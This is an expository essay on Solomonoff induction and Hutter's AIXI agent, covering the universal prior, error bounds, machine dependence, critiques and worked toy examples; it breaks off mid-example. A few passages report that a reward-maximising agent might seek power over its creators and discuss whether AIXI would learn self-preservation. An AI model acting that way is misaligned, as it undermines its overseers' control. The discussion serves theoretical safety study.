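# From Solomonoff induction to AIXI: what adding action selection to a universal predictor changes

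## Solomonoff's universal predictor

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it mathematically rigorous around 1970. The method includes every explanation of the data that a computer program could express, gives shorter programs more weight, and drops each program once the data contradict it. No computer can carry this out exactly, so its interest is theoretical.

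AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on Solomonoff's predictor. It predicts the results of its possible actions and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Theorists have found several ways it goes wrong. Each failure could come from the predictor, from the planning and reward that Hutter added, or from the two together. To tell which, we need to know what the predictor does on its own.

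### The prediction task

A source emits bits one at a time. At each step, the predictor uses the bits so far to assign a probability to each possible value of the next bit, which then appears. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that weather records, share prices and the number series in IQ tests all fit this form once they are coded as bits. The environment is passive because the predictor's output has no effect on the bits that follow.

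The bits may follow a fixed rule, like the binary digits of π, or a random process, like a biased coin. In either case, μ denotes the true rule, and μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with the string x. A forecaster who knew μ would use it directly, but one who does not can use a Bayesian method, which lists candidate rules, gives each a prior weight, and averages their forecasts, shifting weight towards the candidates that predicted well. Bayesian statistics leaves open which candidates to list and how to weight them. Solomonoff proposed including all computable candidates and basing their prior weights on program length.

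### Program length as a measure of complexity

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine followed by its input. Every string of bits is a possible program for a fixed universal machine U. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x.

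*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares two numbers of a thousand digits each. One consists entirely of 9s and has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The other is random and has high complexity, because the shortest program for it has to contain the number itself. The definition also applies to rules, so K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the probabilities μ.

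### The universal prior

Solomonoff's prior, usually written M, assigns to each string x the number

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The sum counts only minimal programs, those that produce x with no unread bits left over, since otherwise every program would be counted again with each possible ending added. If U's input bits were fair coin flips, any particular 10-bit program would come up with probability 2^(−10), so M(x) is the probability that random input makes U produce something beginning with x. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is M(x1)/M(x).

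The sum also includes random processes. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) distinguish programs that compute a fixed output from samplers, which read a description of a random process and then use the rest of their input as the coin flips that drive it. An equivalent definition, up to a constant factor, mixes the probabilistic rules directly and weights each rule ν by 2^(−K(ν)).

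A toy mixture of four programs shows the updating. Suppose that on some machine they have these lengths:

| Program | Output | Length | Weight | Share at start | After 11 | After 111 | After 11110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1s forever | 3 bits | 16/128 | 55% | 76% | 94% | 0 |
| B | 10 repeated | 4 bits | 8/128 | 28% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 110 repeated | 5 bits | 4/128 | 14% | 19% | 0 | 0 |
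| D | 1111, then 0s forever | 7 bits | 1/128 | 3% | 5% | 6% | 100% |

All four programs begin with a 1, so the first bit leaves their weights unchanged. For the second bit, A, C and D predict 1 and B predicts 0, so the mixture gives 1 a probability of 21/29, or 72%. The second bit is 1, so B drops out and the others keep their relative weights. After 1111 only A and D remain, and the mixture gives a fifth 1 a probability of 16/17. If the fifth bit is 0 instead, A drops out and D, which started with 3% of the weight, holds all of it.

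This procedure combines two old maxims. Epicurus held that one should keep every theory consistent with the evidence, so D is kept. Occam's razor favours the simplest theory, so A ranks first.

### How quickly the errors shrink

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the forecasts of M converge to the true probabilities whenever μ is computable. At each step, take the difference between M's probability for the next bit and μ's, and square it. The expected total of these squares over the whole infinite sequence is at most

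(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

up to an additive constant. A rule with a complexity of 100 bits, roughly the information in a dozen characters of text, therefore allows total squared errors of about 35. Since the total is finite, the errors must tend to zero. With the same 100 bits, M's probability can be off by more than 0.1 on some 3,500 steps at most (in expectation, if the source is random), however long the sequence runs.

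Hutter gives a proof of a few lines for deterministic sequences. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, and let a be the probability that M gave to the bit that actually came at some step. The squared error at that step is (1 − a)², which is never more than −½ ln a. Summed over all steps, these bounds equal −½ times the logarithm of the product of the step-by-step probabilities. That product is at least M's probability for the entire string so far, which never drops below 2^(−K) because the K-bit program predicts every bit correctly and so always contributes 2^(−K) to M's sum. The total squared error is thus at most −½ ln 2^(−K), which equals (ln 2 / 2) · K. On program D's sequence, the toy mixture's squared errors total about 1.0, nearly all of it from the unexpected fifth bit, against a bound of 2.4 for a 7-bit program.

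Probabilities usually serve some decision, so Hutter also bounded the loss. Suppose each guess incurs a loss between 0 and 1, depending on the guess and on the bit that comes, and the predictor always makes the guess with the smallest expected loss under M. Let L be the total expected loss of someone who knows μ and guesses as well as possible. Then the predictor's total exceeds L by at most

2 ln 2 · K(μ) + 2 √(L · ln 2 · K(μ)).

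If each wrong guess counts as one unit of loss, a forecaster who knows the rule behind a deterministic sequence has a loss L of 0, and the second term of the bound vanishes. With K at 100 bits, the universal predictor then makes at most about 139 errors. On a noisy source where even the informed forecaster makes a million errors, the universal predictor makes at most about 16,800 more, or 1.7%.

The figure of 139 is higher than it needs to be. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the underlying result in terms of logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ a when a predictor gives probability a to the bit that occurs. M's total loss exceeds that of any other machine by at most the length of the program that makes U imitate that machine. When M guesses a bit wrong, it has given the true bit a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that bit is at least one. With a 100-bit program,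 M therefore makes at most 100 wrong guesses.

These guarantees limit the total error but don't specify when the errors occur. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that after n ones in a row, the probability M gives to a zero is 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. Some large numbers have very short descriptions, so the probability of a zero jumps at those points. For example, it is higher after 2^20 ones than after a nearby number of ones with no special form. The jumps are small, and their sum is finite.

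The bound on total errors can also be far larger than the number of errors still to come. If a sequence repeats one picture whose shortest description takes a million bits, the bound is on the order of a million. After the first copy, however, a short instruction to repeat it describes the rest of the sequence, and a second theorem in Hutter's paper limits the remaining errors to a small constant.

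### What a change of machine costs

K and M both depend on the universal machine U. For any other universal machine V, there is a program of some fixed length, c bits, that makes U interpret V's programs. Putting this interpreter in front of a program for V gives a program for U with the same output. For every string, complexity measured on U therefore exceeds complexity measured on V by at most c bits, and M on U is at least 2^(−c) times M on V. This is the invariance theorem. Leike notes in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that changing the universal machine changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant, but that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

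The constant may be large. If the interpreter takes 200 bits, a rule of 100 bits on V may need 300 bits on U, and the bound on squared errors rises from 35 to 104. Any string also has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine, because the designer can build the string into the machine. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological and would admit only natural ones, which have a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. They concede that nobody has agreed on the reference machine and that picking the most natural one would be circular.

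Their practical remedy is to put existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, before the data. The string is then long from the start, so the predictions of reasonable machines should differ little. Solomonoff himself was less concerned about the choice of machine. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), he found an objective choice but rejected it because it carried no prior information, which he thought a predictor should have.

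### Missing probability

M is a semimeasure, which means that M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). Under an ordinary probability assignment the two would be equal, because a string's probability is divided entirely between its two continuations. They can differ for M because some programs stop printing but never halt. For example, a 6-bit program that prints 11 and then computes forever without printing anything else would add 2/128 to the toy mixture's probability of 11 and nothing to its probability of 110 or 111.

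No algorithm can identify all the programs that eventually stop printing bits and exclude them, because deciding whether a program will ever print another bit is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. For the same reason, no algorithm can list exactly the computable probability measures. Levin therefore enlarged the class to the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which are those an algorithm can approximate from below. An algorithm can list these, and the mixture of all of them also belongs to the class.

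Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, treats the semimeasure as a formal necessity with no natural interpretation, although some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies when the predictor belongs to an agent. Solomonoff also described a way to rescale M into a true probability measure, but the result is even harder to approximate.

### Why no computer can run it

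M(x) can be approximated from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and adding a program's weight to a running total whenever it produces x. The total rises towards M(x), but no one can tell how far it still has to go, because a short program that has run for a billion steps without output may still print x. The forecast is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such totals, so its approximations can move in either direction.

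No algorithm can compute M. Sterkenburg gives a short form of the argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. This procedure makes the sequence computable, yet the predictor is off by at least one half at every step. Since every computable predictor fails in this way on some computable sequence, and M succeeds on all of them, M is not computable.

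### Occam's razor and the gold standard

Besides pointing to its convergence, advocates present Solomonoff induction as a foundation for Occam's razor and as what Solomonoff called a "gold standard" for practical learning systems to approximate. Sterkenburg disputes both claims.

The objection about Occam's razor concerns what the convergence proof requires, which is that M never fall below some fixed fraction of the true rule's probability, a property called dominance. Program length affects only the size of that fraction. If we swap the weights of A and D in the toy mixture, so that the most complicated program starts with the most weight, the errors still die out on all four sequences. Sterkenburg adds a theorem that the priors obtained from all universal machines are the same ones obtained by mixing the semicomputable semimeasures with any computable positive weights. If dominance explains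 the predictor's success and any such weights guarantee dominance, the preference for short programs seems to play no part in that success.

Hutter had published a result in 2007 that could serve as a reply. If a short program can compute a rival weighting of hypotheses, or approximate it from below, the weight it gives the true rule μ can exceed 2^(−K(μ)) by at most a constant factor. No such rival therefore has a much better error bound in any environment. Many weightings do far worse, so the result singles out weighting by complexity. However, it concerns the size of prediction errors and does not show whether true rules tend to be simple.

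Recent mathematical work gives "simplicity" a more specific meaning but does not settle the dispute. Troiani and Murfet studied data drawn independently from a fixed source and compared M with standard Bayesian statistical models. They proved that −log M for n data points is at most the loss of the best-fitting parameters plus a penalty whose main term is λ log n. The learning coefficient λ is a geometric measure of the model's complexity and equals half the number of parameters in well-behaved models. Their proof constructs a single machine that imitates the Bayesian model and then appeals to dominance, so a critic like Sterkenburg can accept the whole proof.

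Sterkenburg defends Occam's razor itself in a 2025 paper quoted in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The argument uses statistical learning theory and does not assume that the best hypothesis is simple.

The case for treating M as a gold standard rests on an analogy with chess. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that searching the full tree of moves would give perfect play. No machine could finish that search, but programs that use reduced versions of it beat the world champion in 1997. They also list practical methods related to M, including context tree weighting, a compression method that computes an exact average over a very large family of rules for predicting the next bit from the last few.

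Sterkenburg replies that the target is too loosely defined, because any computable method counts as an approximation to M under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time. Every approximation also loses the property that made M attractive, its success on all computable sequences. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders cannot combine their answers to the charges of arbitrariness and uncomputability. They answer the first by saying that different machines eventually lead to the same forecasts, and the second by pointing to computable approximations, but these approximations do not always converge to one another.

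Rathmanner and Hutter write that the exact predictor's forecasts become independent of the machine as the data grow. This holds with probability 1 if a computable rule generates the data, but Sterkenburg points out that for any two of these predictors there are individual sequences on which they never come to agree.

The chess analogy is weakest here because each chess position has one correct value, while M has a different version for each universal machine. The defenders' two papers, which predate Sterkenburg's chapter, already list the dependence on the machine and the crudeness of the approximations among the method's problems. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether an ideal with those problems can still guide anyone.

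In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2023) see a qualitative similarity between Solomonoff induction and neural networks that favour simple functions. Sterkenburg accepts that certain networks have this bias, as measured by a common compression algorithm, and thinks it may be significant. But in Sterkenburg's view, linking the bias to a universal prior adds nothing to the explanation, and the useful work is finding out which data suit that particular bias.

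### What the definition leaves out

This dispute is about forecasts. M takes a string and returns a number, and its definition contains no reward and no ranking of outcomes from better to worse. In the toy mixture, the string 1111 has probability 17/128 and 1101 has probability 4/128, but the higher probability does not make 1111 more desirable.

It contains no actions either. Hutter's loss bound comes closest to including them, since it covers a predictor that makes guesses and incurs losses for bad ones. But the user of the forecasts supplies the table of losses, and M is the same whether that user benefits from correct guesses or wrong ones. The guesses also don't affect the sequence, so a wrong guess adds a loss at that step but doesn't change the next bit.

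## How AIXI is built on the predictor

Hutter builds AIXI on Solomonoff's mixture by making four changes. The agent's actions become inputs to the mixture, part of the incoming data counts as reward, a horizon limits how far ahead rewards matter, and the agent searches possible futures to choose its action. Only the first change affects the forecasts.

Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* describes a stage halfway between predictor and agent, at which the loss depends on an action but the data do not. Someone deciding each morning whether to carry an umbrella is at this stage, because the decision doesn't affect the weather. The best strategy is to minimise each day's expected loss separately, since nothing done today changes tomorrow's choices. The guessing predictor in Hutter's loss bound is also at this stage. Once actions can change later data, minimising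 today's loss may lead to a bad position tomorrow, so the agent has to plan.

### Actions as inputs

The agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent outputs an action aₖ, and the environment then returns a percept eₖ. Hutter models the two as Turing machines, each with a private work tape, that share two other tapes. The agent writes actions on one shared tape and reads the percepts that the environment writes on the other. Since neither machine can read a symbol before the other has written it, the percept in cycle k can depend on the actions up to aₖ but not on any later action. Hutter calls an environment with this property chronological.

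A hypothesis is now a program q that takes in actions and returns percepts. One short program might return 1 whatever the agent does, and another might return 1 only after the action L. Hutter weights these programs by length, as Solomonoff did:

ξ(e₁…eₖ ‖ a₁…aₖ) = Σ 2^(−length of q), where the sum covers all programs q that return e₁…eₖ in response to a₁…aₖ.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the double bar to separate the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which do not. They state the chronological condition as an inequality. For any history of k cycles and any next action, ξ's probabilities for that history followed by each possible next percept add up to at most the probability of the history's own percepts. This limit is the same for every next action, so the agent's choice cannot change how likely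 the past was. The total can be less than this limit, as it was for M.

No such limit applies when one adds up over actions as well. With two actions available, the totals for L and for R can each reach the full probability of the past, which makes twice that probability together. ξ therefore contains no forecast of what the agent will do. A program drops out when it returns a wrong percept, but an unexpected action never counts against any program. (Some variants of AIXI predict the actions too, which turns the agent's own behaviour into evidence about the world.)

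Solomonoff's convergence proof carries over, with the actions as what Hutter calls "pure spectators". For every computable environment μ, the expected squared differences between ξ's forecasts and μ's have a finite sum, but this result covers only the actions the agent actually takes. So far, ξ is a conditional predictor that assigns probabilities to the percepts that would follow any given sequence of actions. Like M, it does not rank those percepts as better or worse.

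### Reward and the symmetry it breaks

The definitions of agent and environment now have the same form. An agent maps the percepts so far to an action, and an environment maps the actions so far to a percept. For example, a thermostat responds to temperatures with heating and a room responds to heating with temperatures, so the formalism allows either one to be the agent. Hutter remarks on this symmetry, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) states it exactly: swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also gives parallel definitions of "policy-like" and "environment-like" probability assignments.

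Hutter breaks the symmetry by splitting each percept into an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ, and by giving the agent the goal of collecting as much reward as possible. In chess, the reward could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Hutter rewards only the agent because humans will eventually be part of the environment, and they want to tell the agent what is good and bad, not the other way round. The environment may still learn from the agent, and could even treat part of the agent's output as a reward, but the definition doesn't require it to.

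Calling one part of the percept a reward doesn't change ξ, since the mixture predicts the reward bits the same way it predicts the others. Including the reward in the percept has the advantage that nobody has to tell the agent beforehand what earns reward. The user of Solomonoff's predictor supplied a table of losses. Hutter moves that table into the unknown environment, so the mixture learns it from experience along with everything else.

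The goal can also be defined outside the percept. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the sum of rewards with a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history. The function must be continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. The environment then needs to return only observations, and the agent's beliefs still come from a universal mixture. Wyeth and Hutter are partly motivated by safety. An agent that maximises an external reward would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose to give, so Wyeth and Hutter want a goal that users can specify separately.

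Both versions assume that a goal is a number whose expected value the agent maximises. The usual defence of this assumption is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) starts from. If someone's preferences between uncertain outcomes satisfy four axioms, the expected value of some utility function reproduces those preferences. One of the axioms, completeness, requires a judgement about every pair of options, and some authors have developed versions of the theorem without it. The theorem does not show that a sum of rewards can express every goal. Wyeth and Hutter note that results of that kind typically assume that the future depends only on the current state, which does not hold in AIXI's setting.

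### The horizon

An agent that sums its rewards over an infinite future may be unable to rank its policies, because a policy that earns 1 in every cycle and one that earns 1 in every tenth cycle both have an infinite total. If the agent maximizes its long-run average reward instead, no finite stretch of time matters, so it could waste its first million cycles without lowering its average. Hutter's basic version therefore gives the agent a finite lifetime of m cycles and counts only the rewards within it.

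An agent's horizon affects its behaviour even when its beliefs stay the same. If each cycle is one move in a series of chess games and only a win earns reward, an agent with a horizon of one cycle expects no reward from most moves. Hutter adds that the agent would still play very badly if the reward also depended on the pieces on the board.

The lifetime is usually unknown, so Hutter considers several alternatives. Geometric discounting multiplies the reward in cycle k by γ^k, where γ is a number below 1 such as the chance of surviving one cycle. Someone then has to choose the resulting time scale of 1/(1 − γ) cycles, which is 100 cycles if γ is 0.99. Another option is to let the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter finds this appealing because people seldom seem to plan further ahead than the number of years they have lived, but is uneasy about building in such a limit from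 the start. Hutter prefers to weight cycle k by 2^(−K(k)), which makes the horizon grow faster than any computable function. An unlimited horizon without discounting can lead an agent to put off its rewards forever.

In 2003 Hutter regarded the horizon as the only significant arbitrary choice in AIXI. Leike's later thesis adds the universal machine to the list.

### The formula

Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) condenses the whole agent into one line. In cycle k, AIXI takes the action

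aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

The symbols in parentheses after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is the universal machine.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. A possible history of the agent's whole life consists of an action and a percept for each of the m cycles. For each history, the sum over q adds up the weights of all programs that would return exactly those percepts in response to those actions. This sum is the mixture ξ. The first k − 1 cycles have already happened, so a program that got any of their percepts wrong contributes nothing. The agent learns only through this elimination. As with M, the sum already covers random environments.

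The square bracket contains the rewards still to come in that history. The sum over oₘrₘ averages over the percepts that might arrive in the last cycle, and the max before it picks the best last action. The same two operations repeat for each earlier cycle, back to the present one. Finally, "arg max" returns the action with the highest value instead of the value. The weights do not add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same total would not change which action is best.

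This alternation of averaging and maximising is called expectimax. It resembles the minimax search of chess programs, with an average over percepts in place of the opponent's best reply. The two operations must follow the order of events, because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. If all the maximising came first, the agent would have to commit to a fixed list of actions at the start.

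Hutter also gives a definition that involves no alternation, and proves that it selects the same actions. Under this definition, AIXI runs each policy against every program that agrees with the history so far and averages the total future rewards using the programs' weights. It then follows the policy with the highest average.

Planning methods of this kind go back to Richard Bellman's equations for sequential decisions, which calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. AIXI uses the complete history as its state, so it does not need to assume that the environment is stable or that the latest observation reveals everything relevant. Because a complete history never repeats, AIXI cannot learn a state's value by visiting it repeatedly, as ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms do. It evaluates each new situation using only the programs still in the mixture.

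### A two-cycle example

Suppose two programs, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits, agree with the history so far. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to 1. The agent has two cycles left and can choose L or R in each. Its percept is a single number, which is also its reward. L gives 0.6 under both programs. R gives 0 under the 3-bit program and 1 under the 5-bit program.

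If the agent starts with L, it receives 0.6 and learns nothing, because both programs predicted that percept. In the second cycle, L is again worth 0.6 and R is worth 0.2, so the agent repeats L and receives 1.2 in total.

Starting with R reveals which program is right. With probability 0.8 the percept is 0, and the agent's best next action is L, for a total of 0.6. With probability 0.2 the percept is 1, and the agent repeats R for a total of 2. The expected total is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.88, so the agent starts with L.

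If the goal changes so that the agent scores each percept x as 1 − x, low numbers become good. The programs, their weights and their forecasts stay the same, but R is now the better first action, at 1.68 against 1.2. The table shows all six possible policies.

| Policy | Sum of percepts, 3-bit program | Sum of percepts, 5-bit program | Expected score, goal x | Expected score, goal 1 − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
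| L, then L | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| L, then R | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| R, then L | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| R, then R | 0 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| R, then L after 0 or R after 1 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| R, then R after 0 or L after 1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 1.68 |

The best policy for either goal is the worst for the other. A predictor with this mixture would give both agents the same forecasts, so the forecasts would not show which goal an agent was pursuing.

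*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) pairs each environment with a dual in which every reward has the opposite sign, and each agent with a dual that responds to a reward of r as the original would respond to −r. The dual agent in the dual environment takes the same actions as the original agent in the original environment, but its total reward has the opposite sign. A positive reward is therefore desirable to an agent only if its rule for choosing actions treats it that way.

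The table also shows the value of reacting to percepts. Under the original goal, the fixed plan "R, then L" is worth 0.80, and letting the second action depend on the first percept raises this to 0.88.

A longer horizon makes that information more valuable. With m cycles left, choosing L throughout is worth 0.6m, while trying R once and then acting on the result is worth 0.68m − 0.48. The two are equal when six cycles are left, and with seven or more the agent should start with R. It then accepts a lower expected reward in the first cycle to gain information, although its beliefs and its scoring of percepts have not changed and the formula contains no bonus for curiosity.

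### In what sense AIXI is optimal

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Other agents can still do better in particular environments. In the example, AIXI chooses L twice and earns 1.2 under either program, while an agent that always chose R would earn 2.0 under the 5-bit program. Shane Legg and Hutter use the same weighted average to measure machine intelligence, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

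This kind of optimality is easy to obtain, because an agent that maximises expected reward under any prior is optimal when the same prior supplies the weights. The claim that AIXI is optimal is therefore only as strong as the case for the universal prior, and Sterkenburg's objections to that prior apply here too.

### Deriving both constructions from the same principles

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, offer a different kind of support by placing four requirements on an agent's behavior and deducing its inner workings from them. They begin with prediction, where an unknown program j generates a sequence, the agent guesses a program i, and a table gives the reward R(i, j).

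Sunehag and Hutter's computability condition requires the agent's guess to be a program. Their rationality conditions concern bets whose payoff depends on which program is the true one. The agent should accept any bet that cannot lose and never refuse one that is certain to win. If it accepts two bets, it should also accept their sum and any positive multiple of either. If it accepts a bet, it should not also insist on taking the opposite side, unless it is indifferent between the two. They prove that an agent satisfying these conditions behaves as if it had a probability pⱼ for each program j and chose the guess i that maximizes Σ pⱼ R(i, j).

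Under the principle of indifference, 0 and 1 are equally likely at each bit of an unknown program, which gives the weights of Solomonoff's prior. The result depends on the coding, which the paper illustrates with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the first bit of the code separates fruit from vegetables, the carrot has probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If each item has its own symbol, all three have probability 1/3. The principle therefore does not determine which universal machine to use.

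The last requirement, time consistency, is that the agent must not change its choice after an observation that agrees with that choice, as long as the stakes stay the same. The agent must therefore update its weights as the toy mixture of four programs does.

To reach AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter replace sequences with environments and guesses with policies. R(i, j) becomes the total reward that policy i earns in environment j, and by the same theorem, the agent should choose the policy with the largest Σ pⱼ R(i, j). The table in the two-cycle example is a small case of this, with six policies and two environments.

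In the derivation, the predictor already maximises expected reward, which is relevant to where goal-directedness comes from. The agent follows the same rule, but it chooses a policy, which helps determine which percepts arrive, while the predictor chooses a guess, which earns a reward but does not affect the sequence. In both derivations the rewards are given at the outset, and no principle favours x over 1 − x as the reward or fixes the horizon.

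The proof also assumes that the stakes shrink towards zero for environments further down the list, an assumption its authors call somewhat restrictive. Their companion paper, *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011), drops this assumption but needs an extra condition to recover ordinary probabilities over an infinite list of environments.

### Known and unknown worlds

Unlike a forecaster who knows the true rule, AIXI acts and has to learn. Hutter's notation labels these two differences separately. He writes SP for sequence prediction and AI for the agent, and uses μ for a system that knows the true rule and ξ for one that relies on the universal mixture.

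| | True rule known | True rule learned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | SPμ | SPξ (Solomonoff's predictor) |
| Agent | AIμ (the informed agent) | AIξ (AIXI) |

The comparison helps locate the source of a fault in AIXI. If AIμ has the same fault, the need to learn cannot be the cause, and the likely causes are the planning, the horizon or the reward. If SPξ has the fault but the informed systems do not, it comes from the mixture. If only AIXI has it, it comes from the combination of learning and acting.

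AIXI's uncomputability comes from the mixture it uses for prediction. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable even though it does no planning. If μ is computable and the horizon and the sets of actions and percepts are finite, a computer could in principle work through the whole expectimax tree for AIμ, which plans with μ instead of the mixture.

In the two-cycle example, suppose the 5-bit program is the true one. AIμ knows this, so it chooses R twice and earns 2.0, while AIXI chooses L twice and earns 1.2. The percepts AIXI receives agree with both programs, so it still gives the true one a probability of only 0.2 at the end. AIXI earns less because it acts on learned beliefs, even though its forecasts for the actions it took were perfect.

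Hutter's loss bound for predictors limits the gap in loss between SPξ and SPμ in terms of K(μ). Hutter shows that no equally useful bound holds for agents, because any agent that starts without knowing μ can lose far more than such a bound would allow, even in simple environments.

The top and bottom rows of the table differ by slightly more than the presence of a planner, because SPξ uses a mixture over sequences and AIXI uses a mixture over environments that respond to actions.

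### Which abilities are built in

Goal-directed behaviour has several parts, and they need not have the same source. Six of them are relevant to AIXI:

| Feature | Meaning | Where it enters the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of outcomes | Some histories count as better than others | The sum of rewards |
| Comparison of actions not taken | The system works out what would follow from actions it then rejects | Each max, applied to forecasts that depend on actions |
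| Lookahead | Effects several cycles away influence the present choice | The repetition of max and Σ up to cycle m |
| Information-seeking | The system gives up reward now for knowledge it can use later | No term of its own |
| Learning | Forecasts improve with experience | The sum over programs |
| Self-preservation | The system acts to keep itself running | No term of its own |

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes abilities that AIXI has by design from those that would have to emerge from its pursuit of reward. The formula includes prediction and planning. It also includes memory, since the agent keeps its whole history, and the short programs that fit that history serve as its knowledge of the world.

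Logical reasoning is not built into AIXI. In Hutter's view, all of AIXI's inference is tentative, and deduction is the limiting case in which probabilities come very close to 0 or 1. Hutter thinks AIXI would learn to reason logically if that helped it collect reward, but says only that this would be interesting to show. He also expects an agent driven entirely by success to be very creative, but adds that nobody has yet formalised or proved this. The paper leaves open whether AIXI would be self-aware, in the sense of having and using a model of itself.

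Hutter also imagines AIXI as the brain of a humanoid robot whose reward depends partly on its battery level and the condition of its body. The robot would start with essentially no knowledge of the world and would need a teacher to keep it from running out of battery. Hutter leaves open whether such an agent could learn self-preservation or would need some of it from the start. The reward already gives the robot a reason to stay charged, so careful behaviour would not show that AIXI protects itself under every goal. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably commit suicide if its upbringing led it to expect maximal reward forever after death.

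Hutter says that most of these claims still lack proofs. The gap extends to prediction, the ability that AIXI takes most directly from Solomonoff. By 2012, Hutter had only weak and limited results to support the expectation that AIXI would predict optimally when correct predictions earn it reward.

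## Giving AIXI prediction tasks and search tasks

Sequence prediction should be the task most likely to make AIXI behave like Solomonoff's predictor. Hutter poses it as a reward task by treating each action as a guess at the next bit. The environment returns a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't need to send an observation as well, because the guess and the reward together reveal the bit. For example, if AIXI guesses 1 and gets a reward of 0, the bit was 0. The environment is passive because the guess affects the reward but not the later bits.

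### An agent that knows the rule

Suppose the informed agent AIμ knows that the next bit has a 70% chance of being 1. Guessing 1 has an expected reward of 0.7, and guessing 0 has an expected reward of 0.3. An agent with a long horizon must also consider how each guess affects its later rewards, but here neither guess affects them. The agent learns the bit either way, and the sequence continues as it would have done. For either guess, the total is

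(probability that the guess is right) + (expected later reward, the same for both guesses),

so the second term cannot change which guess is better.

Hutter's first paper on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), proves this by working backwards from the last cycle. No reward follows that cycle, so the later reward is the same for both guesses. If the reward after a given cycle depends only on which bits have appeared, and not on the agent's guesses, then the same is true of the reward after the previous cycle. The later reward therefore never affects which guess is better, and AIμ always guesses the more probable bit.

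That is what the informed predictor SPμ does. The result holds for any horizon, so looking one step ahead is enough. Over m cycles, the agent's expected reward is m minus the predictor's expected number of errors. Exploration has no value because both guesses reveal the same information.

### What AIXI doesn't know about the task

The slides for Hutter's course, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that looking one step ahead is optimal under two conditions: decisions must not influence later observations, and the agent must know the loss function. AIμ meets both. AIXI faces the same passive environment but doesn't meet the second condition, because it isn't told that a reward of 1 means a correct guess.

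Because of this ignorance, AIXI's mixture ξ lacks a symmetry that μ has. In a prediction task, guessing 1 and getting reward 1 means that the bit was 1, and so does guessing 0 and getting reward 0, so μ gives the two cases the same probability. ξ gives them different probabilities because it contains programs for every kind of task. For example, a program that always returns reward 1 fits the first case but not the second.

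A made-up mixture of three programs shows why this matters. Suppose that they make these forecasts for the current cycle, and that C is the true one:

| Program | Share of weight | Reward for guessing 0 | Reward for guessing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6% | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4% | 1 | 0 |

An agent that looks one step ahead guesses 1, since it gives that guess a 6% chance of a reward and the other guess 4%. It receives no reward, which rules out B and leaves 94% of the weight. Program A cannot describe a prediction task, because one of the two guesses has to be right, but it is consistent with this result and still has most of the weight.

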